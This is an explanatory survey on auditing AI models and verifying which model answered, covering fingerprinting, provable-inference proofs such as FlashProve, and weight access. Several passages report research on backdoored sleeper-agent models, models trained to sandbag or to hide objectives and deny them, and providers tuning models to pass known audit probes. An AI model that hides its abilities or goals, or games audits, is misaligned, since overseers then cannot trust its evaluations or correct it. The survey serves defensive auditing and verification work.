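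Users may not have to find a backdoor to be safe from it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed how to neutralise undetectable backdoors using only queries. However, their guarantees require the correct answers to follow certain simple mathematical patterns, such as a nearly linear function of the input, and correct answers to language model prompts don't.

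In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) applied linear probes to the hidden activations of language models with planted backdoors, which made the models misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probes predicted whether a model was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99, so the method can flag misbehaviour while a model is in use. It doesn't identify the trigger, and a behaviour that arose by accident might be harder to detect than one that researchers trained in.

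### Same outputs, different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the variants they liked. The researchers trained the others by gradient descent to reproduce those pictures.

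A tester who used the pixels as probes would get matching fingerprints from the two networks, even though they were very different inside. In the bred network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or make an eye wink. In the trained network, similar changes mostly distorted the picture, because its skull was composed of many overlapping fragments. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation.

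They suggest that such a structure may make large models worse at generalising and at learning new things, but the skull comparison doesn't test this hypothesis. It does show that the two networks respond differently to changes in their weights. Because it compares an unusual kind of network with an ordinary one, it doesn't show how much internal structure varies among models that companies train in similar ways.

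McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) provide more direct evidence about new inputs in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same training data and differed only in random choices during fine-tuning. Their accuracy on the standard test was between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

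Two models can be equally accurate but give different outputs, since they can make different mistakes. A probe set that included the swapped sentences would have separated many of these copies, but it is hard for a tester to know beforehand that such sentences matter.

No probe can separate two functionally equivalent networks, but applying the same later change to both can make their outputs differ. The ReLU neurons with incoming and outgoing weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) respond differently to quantization, as they do to a training step. If a developer rounds the weights to multiples of 0.25, the first neuron still returns 1 for the input 1, but the second returns 0 because its outgoing weight rounds to 0.

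Further training can also expose differences in language models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues report a contest in which one team trained models to hide some of their ability and another team tried to identify them. The second team couldn't reliably identify them. Black-box methods failed because the models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Training a model on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored its full performance. Models that hadn't been trained to hide ability sometimes improved too, so improvement alone doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. This test requires fine-tuning the suspect model, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow.

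### When the provider knows the probes

A provider who knows a fixed set of probes can make the responses to them look right. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) considers a provider that updates a model and tunes the new version to match the old one on the probes an auditor is likely to use. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that fingerprinting can't prove identity against such a provider. Keeping every probe secret would reduce the problem, but others could not repeat the auditor's check.

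An auditor can split the probes into a public set, which anyone can use to verify a result, and a private set. The auditor replaces the private probes over time, because each use may expose them. If the public fingerprint stays the same while the private one changes, the auditor has evidence that the provider adapted to the public probes.

For example, an altered classifier might match the original on all the public probes but disagree with it on 5% of other inputs. The public probes will never detect the alteration, but 60 random private probes, which nobody could have prepared for in advance, have a 95% chance of producing at least one mismatch. If the classifier disagrees on only one input in 10,000, the same 60 probes will almost certainly miss the change, even though they are private.

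The private probes also have to look like ordinary traffic. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend varying the accounts, locations and usage patterns behind them so that the provider can't recognise the auditor, but they don't test the scheme. Experiments by Hoque and colleagues suggest that the content of the probes matters too, because detectors recognised nearly all the optimised images that existing methods use. Tian's Lineup avoids this problem by auditing turns of ordinary conversation, though it needs the official API for comparison.

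The same paper examines whether auditors can rely on the provider's own identifiers. OpenAI's older interface returned a field called system_fingerprint, which was supposed to identify the configuration behind each reply. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis recorded the field 11,600 times for each of six model names, keeping the prompt, temperature and seed fixed.

| Model name | Share of the most common value | Different values |
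|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Names with a date are supposed to refer to a fixed version, but even the one with the fewest values had 37, so the field is useless as a stable identifier. The models themselves may not have kept changing, though, because OpenAI doesn't fully document what the field means, and two groups of servers with the same weights might return different values. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that this much variation would defeat methods that treat outputs as a direct record of the model. Their data don't establish that, since they report only the field and not how much the replies varied. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated, and its newer interface leaves it out.

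An auditor with access to the served weights could compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if any weight does, and compare it with the hash of the version that passed the audit. The result would not depend on the choice of probes. The auditor would still have to make sure that the provider uses that file to answer customers.

### Proving which model answered

Cryptography can connect a reply to a particular set of weights without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, an open-source prototype that the company's researchers built with academic collaborators. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a short code that fits only those weights. It can later attach a proof to a reply, and the customer checks the proof against the commitment.

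孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, describes the procedure:

1. The provider encodes the weights and publishes the commitment. It does this once per model.
2. The model answers the request in the normal way, and the customer gets the reply without waiting for a proof.
3. Separate hardware repeats the computation and records its steps, including the matrix multiplications, the rounding and the nonlinear functions.
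4. From this record, the provider generates a proof that the steps used the committed weights, followed the stated rules and led to the given output.
5. The customer checks the proof using the commitment, the input and the output.

The proof is a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth with the provider. "Zero-knowledge" means the proof reveals nothing about the weights or intermediate values beyond the truth of the statement. The proof does not hide the model's architecture.

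A customer can check a computation without repeating it. A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s, much simpler than a zkSNARK, shows how. To check a claim that the product of the matrices A and B is C, the checker picks a random vector r and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. For A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [2 0; 1 1] and r = (1, 2), Br is (2, 3) and A(Br) is (8, 18). Multiplying the correct product, [4 2; 10 4], by r also gives (8, 18), but the false product [4 2; 10 5] gives (8, 20). For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, this check takes 75 million multiplications, while computing the product in the ordinary way takes 125 billion. A wrong product can pass by luck, but the chance is tiny if the checker draws r from a large enough range. However, the checker needs to have the matrices, while a zkSNARK has to work without revealing them.

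Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that each token passes through only some of its weights, here about 17 billion. FlashProve does the expensive work only for the weights that a token uses, and also proves that the model chose the right ones. An earlier open-source system, VerInf, had produced a proof for the same model:

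| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Generating a proof for about 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours on one DGX Spark | 58 seconds on one H100 |
| Size of the proof | 93.6 GB | 19 MB |
| Checking the proof | 17.7 hours on 20 CPU cores | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads |

The hardware and the exact statements proved differed, so the table misstates the improvement by an unknown amount. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, adds that a single CPU thread can check a proof in about 21 seconds. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and can then be used for roughly 16 million requests.

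Generating the proofs still takes a lot of GPU time. A batch of 24 requests takes 223 seconds, or about nine seconds each, which is 72 times the GPU time that standard software needs for the same requests. At the heaviest load tested, it is 94 times. This comparison covers only the stage in which the model reads its input. Requests also can't exceed 1,024 tokens, which is far too short for most commercial uses. Anthropic has announced no plan to use FlashProve for Claude, according to Banasiak (2026) in *Koniec z udawaniem. Wykrywanie AI stanie się łatwiejsze*.

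Customers might not need a proof for every reply. Suppose a relay answers 10% of requests with a cheaper model, and the customer chooses 30 replies at random after receiving them and demands proofs. The relay can't produce a valid proof for a reply from the cheaper model, and the chance that all 30 are genuine is 0.9³⁰, or 4%. This works only if the relay can't revise its replies after learning which ones the customer chose. At 58 seconds each, the proofs would take 29 minutes on one H100.

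This calculation doesn't depend on how much the two models differ. That is a large advantage over fingerprinting, since API-TAIL never detected one close relative of Qwen3.8-27B when 10% of the replies came from that relative. With a proof, an unusual conversation history also can't be mistaken for a change of model.

In FlashProve's main test, each proof covered one token after the prompt and showed that the committed model gave this token the highest score, which is a narrower claim than "this model wrote this answer". The researchers also checked every token of a reply, which took no measurable extra time. But most services choose tokens partly at random, and a token that isn't the top choice would fail this check even if it came from the right model. The test also used a version of Llama with its weights reduced to four bits and its arithmetic converted to whole numbers. 孙 lists differences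 in arithmetic among the current obstacles, because a service that computes its answers differently may get a different result from the one in the proof.

A customer must also know which model the commitment refers to. The code doesn't show whether the weights are safe, or whether they are the ones an evaluator tested. An evaluator could resolve the second question by publishing the tested model's commitment with the results. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports considerable interest in this use, because it would let an auditor or customer see whether earlier test results still apply. The check also requires the input, so a provider with a secret system prompt would have to disclose it or find a way to commit to it separately.

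Even a perfect proof of identity leaves the other gaps open. A model with a backdoor can generate valid proofs for all its replies, because the backdoor is part of the committed weights. The proof also comes after the reply, so a customer may act on a tampered answer before learning about the tampering. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, mentions that regulators could check whether a company's chips were running approved models. The proofs would show that the company did the stated work, but they couldn't rule out that it was also training another model elsewhere.

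Customers also have to trust the software. Anthropic's team, with Claude's help, proved the main security properties of the protocol in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs. A mistake in the program that generates proofs would mostly be a problem for the provider, but a mistake in the checker could let a false proof through. The release includes a second, slower checker written in Lean, and the team has proved that it accepts only statements covered by the security theorem. The two checkers agreed on every test proof.

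Methods that need less computation give weaker assurance or require different trust. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to a record of the whole computation and then reveals randomly selected parts of it. This cut proof time from minutes to milliseconds on models including Llama 2 7B. Checking a sample catches a false record only with some probability, which depends on how much of the record is false. The provider can also run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that signs each output together with a description of the software and weights inside. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that this doesn't protect customers from a provider who controls the whole signing system.

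All of these methods need the provider's cooperation. A customer who suspects an unwilling relay still has only its replies to go on.

### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, makes the best-known argument against relying on outputs. It concerns safety audits, but its reasons also apply to checking a model's identity. Queries reveal individual failures without explaining them, so an auditor can't tell how far a failure extends. The auditor also can't study the parts of a system separately, for instance to see whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. With the weights, an auditor can use gradients to find failures, examine the hidden activations, and fine-tune the model to see which latent abilities a little training brings out. Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box"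 access to training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

Developers object that auditors might leak the weights. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can use the weights without taking a copy, either through an interface that runs the auditor's tools on the developer's machines or in a secure room on the developer's premises. Legal agreements can add protection.

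Anybody with an account can carry out a black-box audit, including researchers whom the developer would never allow to examine the weights. Black-box audits also test the whole system that customers use. That system can include a system prompt, filters and tools, which aren't in the file of weights and can change the model's behaviour.

A model's weights contain its whole function, but with current methods nobody can work out from billions of numbers what the model will do in every situation. Many tools for inspecting weights work by choosing inputs or interpreting activations, so, like output fingerprints, they cover only the inputs that somebody tries.

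Two later experiments give mixed evidence. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This supports Casper and colleagues, but the black-box result comes from only one team. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, it is also hard to say how much the weights contributed.

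*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, is a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used other models to write varied prompts. Some tools that worked well in isolation helped the agent little, so the result may partly reflect how well the agent used the tools.

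The agent in *AuditBench* could follow up a suspicious answer with new questions, whereas a fingerprinting test sends every model the same probes. The agent's success is evidence that careful questioning can reveal a good deal without the weights, but it doesn't show that a fixed probe set would have found the same behaviours.
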